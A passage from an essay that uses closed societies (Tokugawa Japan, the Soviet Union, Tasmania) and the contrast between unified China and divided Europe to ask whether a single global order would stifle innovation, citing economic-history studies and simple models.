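The conquerors in all these cases were selective. The French attacked guilds and noble privileges partly because this weakened people who might resist them, but they compromised with nobles when they needed soldiers. The British in Germany and the Americans in Japan kept the organisations they needed to run the country. Defeat therefore does not guarantee that a society will lose its most harmful groups.

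How long a removal lasted depended largely on the people who remained. By 1810, merchants and manufacturers made up about half of the municipal councils in leading Rhineland towns. After the French left, this new elite successfully defended the French legal code against the region's Prussian rulers. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the reforms. Japan's new farm owners had a strong interest in defending the land reform, while the West German banks had no reason to stay divided once the occupiers had gone.

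In each case, an outside force removed the coalitions. Even Prussia, which reformed itself, did so after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. Its officials had been debating the end of serfdom since the later eighteenth century, but the government formally abolished it only in 1807 and ended guild restrictions in 1810.

Outsiders can do this because they do not depend on local guilds or landlords for support. The central authority of a single global order could likewise abolish the privileges of a province's groups if it did not need them. But it would depend on the groups closest to it, and no outsider could remove those.

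## Closed societies

French and American armies changed Germany and Japan by going there. Societies that kept foreigners out, or that the sea cut off, are closer to a single global order, which would have no foreigners. But no large society has ever closed itself completely, and the best-known closed societies restricted different things.

| | Trade | Ideas | Movement | Outside military threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
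| Tokugawa Japan, 1639–1853 | A little, mostly through Nagasaki | Ban on Christianity, with some Western science after 1720 | Nobody could legally leave | Almost none until about 1800 |
| Soviet Union, 1930s–1980s | A state monopoly | Heavy censorship | Very few could leave | Severe |
| Tasmania, until about 1800 | None | None | None | None |

### Japan under seclusion

The Tokugawa shoguns, a dynasty of military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. In the 1630s they forbade their subjects to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The only Europeans who could still trade were a few Dutch merchants, who were soon confined to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki, and Japan had some trade with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. About 260 lords ran semi-independent domains under the shogun. After a rebellion in 1637–38, the country had no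 major war for over two centuries. Tokugawa Japan is probably the nearest thing in history to a small world order, because it had one authority over many lesser governments and hardly any contact with outsiders.

It did not stand still. Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues (2018), in *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874*, estimate income per person in 1990 international dollars, a unit that allows for differences in prices. Their last figure before Japan opened is for 1846, and the other countries' figures are for 1850 or close to it:

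| Income per person | 1600 | About 1850 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $1,077 | $2,997 | +178% |
| Japan | $667 | $903 | +35% |
| Netherlands | $1,825 | $2,397 | +31% |
| Spain | $876 | $1,144 | +31% |
| Italy | $1,224 | $1,306 | +7% |
| India | $682 | $556 | −18% |
| China | $865 | $600 | −31% |

During seclusion, income in Japan grew slightly more than in Spain or the Netherlands, and much more than in Italy, although all three had dangerous neighbours throughout. Japan fell from 62% of the British level to 30%, but Britain's growth was exceptional, so this is not strong evidence against seclusion. Japan started out poorer and so had more room to catch up, but seclusion made it difficult to borrow the foreign technology that catch-up growth depends on.

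The Japanese figures are rough. With a margin of error of 10% either way, growth between 1600 and 1846 could have been as low as 11%. Nobody recorded the output of manufacturing and services, so Bassino and colleagues inferred it from population density and the size of towns, using how these related to output in 1874, 1890 and 1909. If that relationship was different a century earlier, their figures for cottage industry are wrong.

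Higher income is also weak evidence of better technology in this case. Almost all the income growth came after 1721, when the population stopped rising. The population had nearly doubled from 17 million in 1600 to 31 million, and then famines in the 1780s and 1830s helped keep it near that level. Farm output kept growing, so there was a third more food per person by 1846. Output per unit of farmland rose by only 38% between 1600 and 1874, or about 0.12% a year. Rural cottage industry was livelier, but it did not lead to factories until foreign machines arrived.

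### What trade alone would have added

Western governments forced Japan to open its ports to trade in 1859. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used this opening to estimate what seclusion had cost Japan. They defined the cost as the extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–53, just before it opened, to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

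Suppose a bale of silk sold for 100 silver coins before Japan's ports opened, and a merchant can now trade it abroad for cotton cloth that used to cost 150 in Japan. The country gains at most 50 coins. The gain is probably smaller, since some people who buy the cloth at its new low price would not have paid the old one. Bernhofen and Brown applied this reasoning to all of Japan's trade and found that the gain was at most about 8 or 9% of national income.

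An extra 9% would have raised Japan's income per person in 1846 from $903 to $984. If Japan had stayed at 62% of the British level, its income per person would have been about $1,855. Missing out on cheap foreign goods therefore explains less than a tenth of Japan's decline relative to Britain. The rest must have come from other effects of seclusion, such as the absence of foreign machines and methods, or from causes unrelated to seclusion, including whatever made Britain unusual.

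### Guilds, and what happened without them

Japan's merchant guilds fit Olson's account of how groups accumulate. In the early seventeenth century the shogunate (the shogun's government) forbade merchants to collude. A century later it was promoting guilds to help control prices, and in the 1770s and 1780s it promoted them more actively in order to tax them. Each member held a licence to trade, which he could leave to his heirs but could sell only with the other members' approval. *Debt, Merchants, and the State in Early Modern Japan* reports that lenders also formed coalitions to punish lords who did not repay them, and that the lords' constant deficits gave merchants control over important parts of economic policy.

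By Olson's reasoning, the spread of guilds should have slowed the economy. Okazaki (2001), in *The Role of the Merchant Coalition in Premodern Japanese Economic Development*, argues that they helped it grow, because the courts were unreliable. The shogunate announced ten times between 1661 and 1843 that its officials in Edo, now Tokyo, would not hear lawsuits over ordinary interest-bearing loans, so merchants needed another way to collect unpaid debts.

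The guilds punished dishonesty with boycotts. In 1741 the salt wholesalers agreed that if a broker cheated any one of them, they would all stop trading with him. Weavers in the town of Kiryu, who supplied yarn to people working at home, had a similar rule against anyone who stole it. These threats worked because the guilds had monopolies. A dishonest broker would have had little to fear if he could buy salt elsewhere. The monopolies that let guilds overcharge customers therefore also helped them enforce contracts.

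The shogunate then ran something close to an experiment. It blamed the guilds for rising prices and banned them in 1841, but gave up and allowed them again in 1851. Okazaki compares the nine years from 1842 to 1850 with the nine years before:

| | 1833–41 | 1842–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the real money supply | +0.6% | −2.3% |
| Average correlation between rice prices in 13 regions | 0.82 | 0.49 |
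| Correlation between general prices in Edo and Osaka | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Okazaki treats the real money supply as a rough guide to the size of the economy. The correlations between rice prices in different regions measure how well merchants were moving goods from places where they were cheap to places where they were expensive. These correlations were weaker during the ban in 70 of the 78 pairs of regions. Okazaki (2004), a later version of the study, adds that inflation rose, the opposite of what the shogunate wanted.

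Some of the damage may have had other causes. One of the ten announcements about lawsuits came in 1843, so lenders in Edo lost the help of the courts soon after they lost their guilds. The years before the ban also included the terrible harvests of 1836 and 1837. A famine that raises the price of rice everywhere makes regional prices move together even if trade between regions is poor, so the correlation between regional prices might have fallen afterwards even without the ban. But the shrinking of the money supply during the ban is harder to attribute to other causes, because there were no severe famines in those years.

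This study measures trade and credit, and nine years is too short to judge the effect on invention. The guilds could have supported commerce while obstructing new methods. But the ban is good evidence against assuming that any organised group does nothing useful. When the French abolished guilds in the Rhineland, they also introduced a civil code and courts to apply it, whereas the shogunate put nothing in the guilds' place. A world government that broke up its interest groups would need to know which useful jobs they had been doing.

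### Dutch learning and the ban of 1790

The shoguns restricted Christianity much more strictly than science. In 1720 Tokugawa Yoshimune relaxed the rules on imported books that did not promote Christianity. Half a century later, a few physicians took a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed criminal and found that its drawings were more accurate than the Chinese ones they had studied. They published a translation in 1774. "Dutch learning" spread to astronomy, geography and gunnery. When smallpox vaccine finally reached Nagasaki in 1849, physicians who had studied Dutch medicine carried it across the country within months.

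A very small opening was enough to bring a good deal of knowledge into Japan, because people there were looking for it. Political criticism was more dangerous, and in 1839 the shogunate punished several scholars of Dutch learning who had criticised its policy of driving away foreign ships.

The best-known attempt to control teaching came in 1790. Matsudaira Sadanobu, the shogun's chief minister, ordered the academy that trained the shogunate's officials to teach only the Confucianism of Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century Chinese philosopher. The order formally applied only to that school, but many lords adopted the same doctrine in their domain schools, partly because the shogunate approved of it. Other lords and many private academies went on teaching rival doctrines. This resembles Hume's account of how a famous doctrine spreads within one country and how borders slow it down, though these borders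 only separated domains.

Political thought also kept changing. Scholars of the "National Learning" movement studied Japan's oldest texts and put the emperor, who had no real power, at the center of their idea of the country. Writers in Mito, a domain ruled by a branch of the Tokugawa family, urged loyalty to the emperor. Rebels later used these ideas against the shogunate.

The law changed far less than opinion did. Samurai and commoners still had different legal rights in the 1860s, as they had in the 1600s. This is a fair example of value ossification in public institutions, but not of value lock-in. Within about five years of the shogunate's fall, the new government had abolished most legal distinctions between hereditary classes. It had also stopped enforcing the ban on Christianity, partly because Western governments demanded it.

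### Domains, then warships

The domains gave Japan some internal competition. Lords made their own laws, kept their own soldiers and often issued paper money. They competed to sell local specialities, such as sugar and paper, in Osaka's markets. But no lord could conquer another, and the shogunate could move lords to other domains or take their land. It also made them spend much of their time in Edo and leave their families there as hostages.

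The effect of this peace on technology is clearest in weapons. During the civil wars of the sixteenth century, Japanese gunsmiths had copied Portuguese guns and made them in enormous numbers. When the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in 1853, most Japanese soldiers who had guns still used matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned around 1700. The lords had little reason to pay for better guns while they could not fight each other and no foreign power was invading.

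Some domains responded to the foreign threat before the shogunate did. Saga, which shared the duty of guarding Nagasaki, began building a furnace for iron cannon in 1850, following a Dutch book. Its leaders had good reason to worry, since Britain had defeated China eight years earlier. After Perry's visit, the large domains of Satsuma and Choshu bought Western weapons, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate.

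The new government replaced the domains with prefectures, introduced compulsory schooling and a conscript army, and dissolved the guilds again. It also replaced the samurai's hereditary pay with government bonds. Some samurai rebelled, most seriously in Satsuma in 1877, but the majority accepted the exchange. *Japanese Institutions and Organisations* describes the period after 1868 as an attempt to catch up with the Western powers by borrowing their law, political institutions and technology. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a foreign threat encourages reform most when a large improvement is available.

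The treaties also limited Japan's tariffs, to about 5% on most goods after 1866, so its producers could not easily form new cartels protected from foreign competition. Olson thought this helped to explain the rapid growth that followed.

Competition among the domains did not renew Japan on its own in more than two hundred years, but the domains were essential once Perry arrived. They had treasuries, armies and experienced officials, so they could replace a failing government. If the shogunate had abolished them in 1650, it might have been the only organisation capable of responding to Perry. Even without Perry, the domains might eventually have overthrown the shogunate, since its finances were poor and peasant protests were becoming more common.

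### A strong rival and a slowing economy

Japan's rulers had closed borders and no serious enemy, so it is hard to tell which made them slow to change. The Soviet Union also had closed borders, but it faced a very strong enemy. By 1939 it was one of the world's two largest arms producers, according to work reviewed in *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024). During the Cold War it became the only strategic rival of the United States, although its economy was less than half as big.

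The threat did not keep the Soviet economy growing quickly. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* reports total factor productivity growth of 0.6% a year in the 1930s and 2.8% in the 1950s. This growth rate then fell each decade and was negative in the 1980s. Economists disagree about why it fell.

Murrell and Olson blamed collusion among the dictator's subordinates, who learned to hide what their factories could really do. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, agreed that Soviet performance had worsened relative to other countries. They found that, after accounting for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. But they estimated that productivity growth stayed roughly constant from 1950 to 1987, while the return on extra capital fell.

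They explained this by a low elasticity of substitution, which means that machines were poor replacements for workers. If a workshop has ten sewing machines and ten tailors, ten more machines add little unless somebody finds a way for one tailor to run two. Let *k* be capital per worker, and let *s* be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In the standard formula for an economy with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) changes in proportion to

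*k*^((σ − 1)/σ).

Suppose *s* starts at one half and capital per worker grows by 6% a year, which adds 3 percentage points to annual growth. After about 24 years, capital per worker has quadrupled. If σ is 1, *s* and the contribution to growth are unchanged. If σ is 0.4, the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) has fallen to an eighth of its starting value, *s* is one ninth, and the same 6% growth in capital per worker adds only about 0.7 points. Annual growth is then more than 2 points lower, even though productivity is improving as fast as before. On this account, the Soviet Union could have slowed without any build-up of coalitions.

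The estimates behind it were not secure. Beare's *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008) found an error that substantially changed the results. Easterly and Fischer's *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008) accepted the criticism but said a modified version of their model still pointed to low substitution. Later work reviewed by Zhuravskaya and colleagues supports a mixture of explanations. Nakamura (2015) found both a low elasticity of substitution and a downward trend in productivity growth. Voskoboynikov (2021), using official statistics from the archives, found that productivity in Soviet industry fell between 1974 and 1985.

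Murrell and Olson's account fits a fall in productivity growth better than Easterly and Fischer's original one, but collusion is only one possible cause. The Soviet government also invested heavily in the far north and east, where costs were high. One study estimated that about 35% of the people in the coldest regions would not have settled there in a market economy.

The two accounts may also overlap. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after it had done well, so a manager who replaced scarce workers with machines could expect a harder target the next year. The difficulty of replacing workers with machines may therefore have come partly from bad incentives rather than from a fixed feature of Soviet factories. Growth accounting can't settle this, because it measures how output responded to extra machines, not why managers used them so badly.

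Evidence from the arms industry supports collusion more directly. The army stationed its own inspectors in the factories, but it needed the weapons, so they could not reject everything that was substandard. Instead, the producers agreed to improve quality, and in return the inspectors helped them overstate quantity. This happened in the industry most exposed to foreign competition, which suggests that even a ruler who badly needs accurate weapons counts may get false ones from his own inspectors.

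Rivalry did produce results where the government concentrated money on a few measurable goals, as in the space and nuclear programmes, which were generously funded during the Cold War. Zhuravskaya and colleagues caution that there is no systematic evidence on the performance of Soviet research as a whole, but Soviet rockets were clearly more successful than Soviet consumer goods. Military competition pushed the government to innovate in what it would need for a war, and did much less for everything else. It may even have done harm, since Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that defence spending contributed modestly to the decline.

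The Soviet government also tried to create internal competition. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev replaced most industrial ministries with over a hundred regional councils so that he could compare regions' results. Regional party leaders whose industry grew faster became more likely to be promoted. Growth improved in regions with a wide range of industries but fell in specialised ones, probably because they depended on supplies from regions whose leaders were now competitors. After Khrushchev lost power in 1964, his successors brought the ministries back. China later had more success with a similar system of about thirty largely self-contained provinces. So a central authority can create useful rivalry among its subordinates, but the results depend heavily on the design, and the next leader can abolish the system.

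Censorship kept the Soviet Union's official values much the same for decades, but they lost their influence within a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed controls in the late 1980s. Many citizens had evidently stopped believing in them long before they could say so. Soviet citizens could also compare their lives with what they had heard about the West, while people in a single global order would have no outside society to compare with their own.

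### Tasmania and the number of people

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with one of the simplest sets of tools anthropologists have recorded. They no longer used bone tools, which their ancestors had made, and they had stopped eating most kinds of fish.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population was too small to keep difficult skills alive. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse than their teacher, typically by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and a few people do better through luck or insight. In a population of *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

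−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

A larger population is more likely to produce someone who surpasses the teacher. Skill improves only if the population, *N*, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). This threshold is about 1,700 people for a skill with α/β = 8 and about 4,600 for a harder one with α/β = 9. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep getting better at the first skill and slowly lose the second.

Critics doubt both the model and its application to Tasmania. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on population size, and that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the food they chose to collect. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in a 2016 review that the evidence linking population size to complex technology was weak. Some evidence does support Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific island societies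 with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, though they studied only ten societies. Population size probably matters for some skills, but the Tasmanian case does not prove it.

Henrich's formula does not include rivalry. Tasmania had several peoples who traded and sometimes fought with one another, but they still lost their bone tools. Japan had only about 3% of the world's population in 1800, and it might have lagged behind simply because it was cut off from the discoveries of the other 97%, even if its institutions had been excellent.

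That makes the record of closed societies less worrying for a single global order, which would include everybody. It would have more people than any society in history, which would be an advantage as long as they could learn freely from one another. A world authority that allowed only one approved institute to study a subject would lose much of that advantage.

### Where the new ideas came from

All three societies fell behind an outside world that kept innovating, and historians judge them by comparison with it. Tokugawa Japan looks stagnant next to Britain's growth. If the whole world had grown at the pace Japan did between 1600 and 1846, income would have taken over 500 years to double, but there would have been no richer country to compare with. People might well have regarded such slow progress as normal.

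The outside world also gave closed societies a way to catch up. After 1868, Japan imported railways, telegraphs and spinning mills, and hired foreign engineers to teach people how to use them. The Soviet Union bought whole factories from Western firms during its first drive to industrialise. The Tasmanians never had such a chance, because British colonisation began in 1803 and brought violence and disease that killed most of them within a few decades.

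Japan's recovery is therefore poor evidence that a stagnant world order would recover. Japan's reformers sent officials abroad between 1871 and 1873 to see what worked, and they could choose among institutions that other countries had already tested. The people of a stagnant world order might remove every group that was blocking change and still have to invent new institutions themselves.

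## Unified empires and competing states

Tokugawa Japan and the Soviet Union both fell behind Western Europe or countries Western Europeans had founded. No single ruler controlled Western Europe after Rome fell. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) counts 37 European states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300, whereas one authority ruled China for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD. Many historians think this difference helps explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe. If they are right, that is important evidence for premise 3, the claim that external competition keeps the opponents of change in check.

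### How division might have helped

Hume made an early version of the argument that Europe benefited from being divided into competing states. The best-known modern versions are in Eric Jones's *The European Miracle* (1981), Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) and Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019). Jones saw the system of states as a kind of insurance, because one ruler's mistake did not bind the others. Scheidel thinks Europe's great advantage was that nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. The usual example is Columbus, who could ask Spain for ships after the king of Portugal turned him down.

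At least three different mechanisms could be at work, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

One is military rivalry. A ruler whose weapons fall behind may lose his throne, so he pays for better ones, and some of the skills spread to civilian industry. In the 1770s, for example, John Wilkinson's method of boring cannon made it possible to produce accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines.

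Rulers may also compete for taxpayers and traders. After a Spanish army took Antwerp in 1585, many of its Protestant merchants and weavers left for Amsterdam. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, well over 100,000 of his subjects fled abroad. The economist Erik Hornung found that Prussian towns that took in more of these refugees had more productive textile workshops over a century later.

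If rulers had competed mainly by offering low taxes, though, European taxes should have been low. They were much higher than China's. Ko and colleagues report these figures for 1750:

| | Tax per person, in grams of silver |
|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 189 |
| England | 109 |
| France | 49 |
| European average | 58 |
| China | 12 |

The average European paid taxes worth about 27% of the cost of bare subsistence, and the average Chinese subject about 6%. The Dutch had the highest taxes and still attracted refugees, so people who moved there presumably cared more about toleration and secure property than about low taxes. Also, most Europeans were peasants who couldn't easily leave.

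Mokyr emphasises the remaining mechanism, which is that thinkers could move or publish abroad. Descartes did most of his work in the Dutch Republic, Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, and a printer in Leiden published Galileo's last book in 1638, while Galileo was under house arrest near Florence. But Mokyr adds that European scholars belonged to one intellectual community. They wrote to each other across borders, often in Latin, so an author who offended one prince still had readers across Europe. Without a shared language of learning, Europe's many states would still have offered him refuge, but he would have had a much smaller audience.

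A single global order would keep the large audience but lose the independent places of refuge.

### When military rivalry produces better weapons

Gunpowder came from China, yet by the 1700s Europeans dominated its use. Rivalry alone can't explain this lead, because rulers fought each other all over Eurasia. The economic historian Philip Hoffman explains it in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) with a tournament model, in which rulers spend money to win a prize and learn by fighting.

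Two rulers can fight over a prize worth *P*, such as a province. Taking part costs each of them a fixed amount *b*, for things like a fleet and a tax office. Each then chooses how many resources, *z*, to put into the war. Ruler 1 pays *c*₁ per unit and ruler 2 pays *c*₂, and these costs include the political trouble of raising taxes. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of all the resources in the war, so ruler 1 chooses *z*₁ to maximise

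*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁.

If both rulers do this, together they use *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) units. Ruler 1's expected gain before paying the fixed cost *b* is *P* × (*c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))², and he takes part only if this is at least *b*. Each unit gives the rulers another chance to discover a better gun or military drill, so more spending tends to bring better discoveries, which the other side copies before the next war.

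Suppose the prize is worth 100 and taking part costs 10:

| Cost per unit for each ruler | Weaker ruler's expected gain before the fixed cost | Resources used in war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 | 50 | War, with a lot of learning |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 12.5 | War, with little learning |
| 1 and 3 | 6.25 | 0 | The weaker ruler stays out, so nobody learns |

In the model, therefore, rulers must be evenly matched, able to raise money cheaply, and convinced that the prize is worth a war. They must also fight with the new technology and be able to copy each other's improvements. European rulers met these conditions for about three centuries. China often did not, because it was usually far stronger than its settled neighbours and its most dangerous enemies were steppe horsemen, against whom early guns were of little use.

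A single global order would have no rival armies and so no such tournament, and most people would probably be glad if weapons improved more slowly. The slowdown would matter only to the extent that civilian technology depends on military spending, and Hoffman's model does not cover that dependence.

### Why China unified and Europe did not

The factors that unified or divided a region may also have affected its growth directly. For example, if a jagged coastline both divided Europe and gave it cheap sea transport, a simple comparison with China would overstate the benefits of political division by including some that came from sea transport.

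Ko and colleagues think China unified and Europe stayed divided mainly because of the direction of outside threats. China had one very dangerous frontier, in the north, where nomads could raid farms and retreat across the steppe. Small states lacked the resources to defend themselves against raids on that scale, but an empire could concentrate its forces there. Western Europe faced Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Muslim armies from the south, so each region did better with its own defences. Charlemagne's empire broke up in the ninth century while his successors struggled with attacks from all these directions.

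They tested the Chinese half of this theory on 203 decades between 220 BC and AD 1839. An additional nomadic attack reduced the chance that China was unified in the same decade by 1.2 percentage points, but raised the chance in the next decade by about 2 points. Because unity tended to persist, these effects accumulate, and one more attack in every decade would raise the chance of unity by 6.3 points in the long run, or by 8.3 points in a version of the model that also accounts for unity's effect on the number of attacks. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade, which implies that its chance of unity was roughly 16 to 21 points higher than it would have been with no attacks.

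This is decent evidence that the steppe influenced unification, though attacks also became less frequent in the decade afterwards, so unification affected the attacks too. There was no comparable test for Europe, because data on the number of states exist only at hundred-year intervals. The theory also can't explain why Europe kept dividing after 1100, when outside threats had mostly receded. Ko and colleagues suggest that by then independent cities and a powerful Church stood in the way of any new empire.

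Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, simulated how states would form on a detailed map of Eurasia. Mountains and other obstacles were enough to produce a divided Europe and a unified China. Differences in farmland produced the same result without them, mainly because of a large and very productive region in northern China. The simulation shows that geography could have produced the pattern, but it can't show which part of geography did.

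Neither study measures innovation, so both leave open whether division made Europe more inventive. But the work on the steppe does show that China faced severe external competition for most of its history, contrary to its common description as an empire without rivals. China mostly lacked competition from societies whose farms, workshops and laws were worth copying. Nomads could conquer a Chinese dynasty but could hardly outgrow it or attract many of its people.

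### Song, Ming and Qing China

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the usual counterexample to the claim that China stagnated. Its craftsmen invented movable type, its sailors began to navigate by compass, its merchants and officials created paper money, and its armies used gunpowder in bombs and fire-lances. Jones himself wrote that China came "within a hair's breadth of industrializing in the fourteenth century", soon after the dynasty fell.

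Defenders of the fragmentation thesis can reply that the Song had strong neighbours. From 1005 it paid the Liao, a state on its northern border, a yearly tribute in silver and silk. Another northern power, the Jin, took the northern half of Song territory in 1127. The pressure clearly encouraged work on gunpowder, but it explains the advances in printing and farming less convincingly. In 1012, for example, the emperor had fast-ripening rice from Fujian distributed to drought-stricken provinces further north, which a unified government could do more easily than several rival ones. The Song shows that a large empire with enemies can be inventive, but leaves open whether one without enemies would be.

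Ming China (1368–1644) is the best-known example of one government halting progress everywhere it ruled. Between 1405 and 1433 it sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa, then stopped and let its shipyards decay. No other Chinese ruler could take over the project, as Spain later took up Columbus's. But the Ming stopped partly because of external competition. They had to pay for defences against the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449, and warships were useless on the steppe.

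The Qing dynasty (1644–1912) came closer to having no rivals. In the late 1750s its armies destroyed the Dzungars, the last great power of the steppe, and it faced no comparable enemy until the British attacked in 1839. The historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese armies roughly kept up with European ones until the eighteenth century and fell badly behind during this long peace, a timing that fits Hoffman's model well.

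The Qing economy is harder to interpret. Its markets were active and its population more than doubled between 1700 and 1850, but income per person fell. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the later eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead because it had accessible coal and American colonies. Some economists think the gap opened earlier. If Pomeranz is even partly right, political unity can't have been an overwhelming handicap for most of Chinese history.

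### Rome, and divided places that stayed poor

The Roman Empire is difficult evidence for both sides because it spread glassblowing, concrete and watermills around the Mediterranean but made few fundamental inventions during its two most peaceful centuries. The historian Suetonius says an engineer offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns. Vespasian rewarded him but refused to use the invention, because he wanted the common people to keep earning their food through paid work. This is only an anecdote, but such a decision would affect a whole empire at once.

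The early Middle Ages are a problem for the fragmentation thesis. After the western Roman empire fell in the fifth century, trade and towns collapsed in much of Europe, and several centuries of division brought little innovation. Even if the later recovery owed a lot to competing states, steam engines came more than a thousand years after the empire fell. Division was therefore clearly not sufficient for the Industrial Revolution, though it may have been necessary.

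Eighteenth-century India is another example. As the Mughal Empire weakened, the Marathas, Mysore, Hyderabad and others fought one another almost constantly. There was some military innovation, and the British copied Mysore's iron-cased rockets. But no industrial revolution followed, and Britain conquered most of the country. Hoffman attributes this to Indian rulers finding it politically difficult to raise taxes, as in the row of the table where both costs are 4. India also had very little printing in its own languages, so it lacked much of what let European scholars reach readers abroad. The rivalry may also have been too short, since it lasted only a few generations before the conquest.

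Britain industrialised before the most divided regions of Europe. It had one government and a large home market, with powerful rivals across the sea, while Germany and Italy had dozens of small states and many tolls. Britain seems to have succeeded by combining unity at home with competition abroad. A single global order could have the unity but would have no outside rivals.

These comparisons can't settle the matter, since Western Europe and China also differed in religion, family structure, coal and much else, and the Industrial Revolution happened only once.

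### What rivalry cost, and what unity cost

European governments spent most of those high taxes on war. The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) killed several million people, and parts of Germany lost over half their population. European rivalry also led to conquest overseas. Hoffman lists colonialism and the slave trade among the consequences of Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons, so people who got none of the benefits suffered much of the harm.

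China had fewer wars than Europe, but they were deadlier. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. These numbers are rough. Most of the victims died of hunger and disease when a whole empire broke down. After the Mongols invaded in the thirteenth century, China's population fell by about 30 million, or nearly a third. Europe's only comparable loss after the fall of Rome was the Black Death.

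That comparison favors Europe because it stops in 1750. The two world wars, which began as conflicts between European states, killed at least 70 million people.

Ko and colleagues suggest that China's disasters also interrupted its technological development, because knowledge held mainly in people's heads can disappear quickly when many of them die. They do not test this conjecture. It would apply only partly to a single global order, which would face no invaders and could store knowledge in many places, although a collapse from within could still affect everyone at once.

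### Catholic censorship in Italy

The evidence on ideas is more precise than that on growth, because researchers can count books. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first long Roman list of prohibited books, which developed into the *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*. The Church's censors later banned works on a Sun-centred universe and on atoms. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) estimated how much this censorship harmed Italian scholarship in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*.

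They collected the names of professors and academy members from 1400 to 1750 and counted every edition of each scholar's work in modern library catalogues. These are the medians:

| Publications per scholar | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
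| All of Europe | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

At first, the authors the Church censored were far more successful than the rest. Later the gap shrank, and the share of scholars with a censored work fell from 11% to 5%. The Church may have become more lenient, but talented people may also have moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a good mathematician, gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law.

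To separate these effects, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the one before. Authors can write "compliant" or "revolutionary" books, and printers choose which to publish. If the Church removes some revolutionary books, the next generation has fewer to learn from and writes worse ones, so printers turn to compliant books and the damage builds up over time. In their main estimate, the Church suppressed only 18% of revolutionary books, but this cut the share of revolutionary authors from 52% to 29%. Without censorship, the share would have risen to 62%.

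They conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher by 1680–1749, at about 6.0 instead of 4.2. This means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. About half of the loss came from people switching to compliant work. Italy's falling income explains much less, since constant income would have raised the logarithm by only 12%.

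An effect that large is a reason for some caution. Other versions of the model give figures between 27% and 59%, but all assume the model includes the main causes of Italy's decline. The counts also include reprints from later centuries, so they partly measure which authors became famous. In the model's favour, it roughly reproduces the rise of British publications when Blasutto and de la Croix remove censorship and start Britain at a lower level of knowledge. They did not use the British publications to estimate the model.

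Italy was divided into many states throughout, but this did not prevent censorship by the Church, which operated in all of them. Division did limit the censorship because, as Blasutto and de la Croix point out, the Church had to avoid making any Italian state so unhappy that it might start protecting heretics. Venice, for example, sheltered Paolo Sarpi, a friar who defended it against the pope and whose critical history of the Council of Trent was published in London in 1619. But in 1593 Venice had handed the philosopher Giordano Bruno over to Rome, where the Church had him burned.

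### Literary persecution in Qing China

Qing emperors could punish an author anywhere in China without asking another government. They were Manchus ruling a mostly Han Chinese population, and they looked for disloyalty in poems, diaries and even dictionaries. In 1777 the Qianlong emperor decided that Wang Xihou, an elderly dictionary-maker, had shown too little respect for an official dictionary. The local governor had found nothing seriously wrong with Wang's book. The emperor had Wang executed and nearly executed the governor too, so other officials learned to report anything doubtful.

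Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, studied 86 such cases between 1661 and 1788. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how places changed after their first case with how other places changed over the same period. They mainly measured the number of local charities, such as soup kitchens and orphanages, as a sign of people's willingness to work together. After its first case, a district had on average 38% fewer charities than it would otherwise have had. The gap widened for four decades and had not closed by the early twentieth century.

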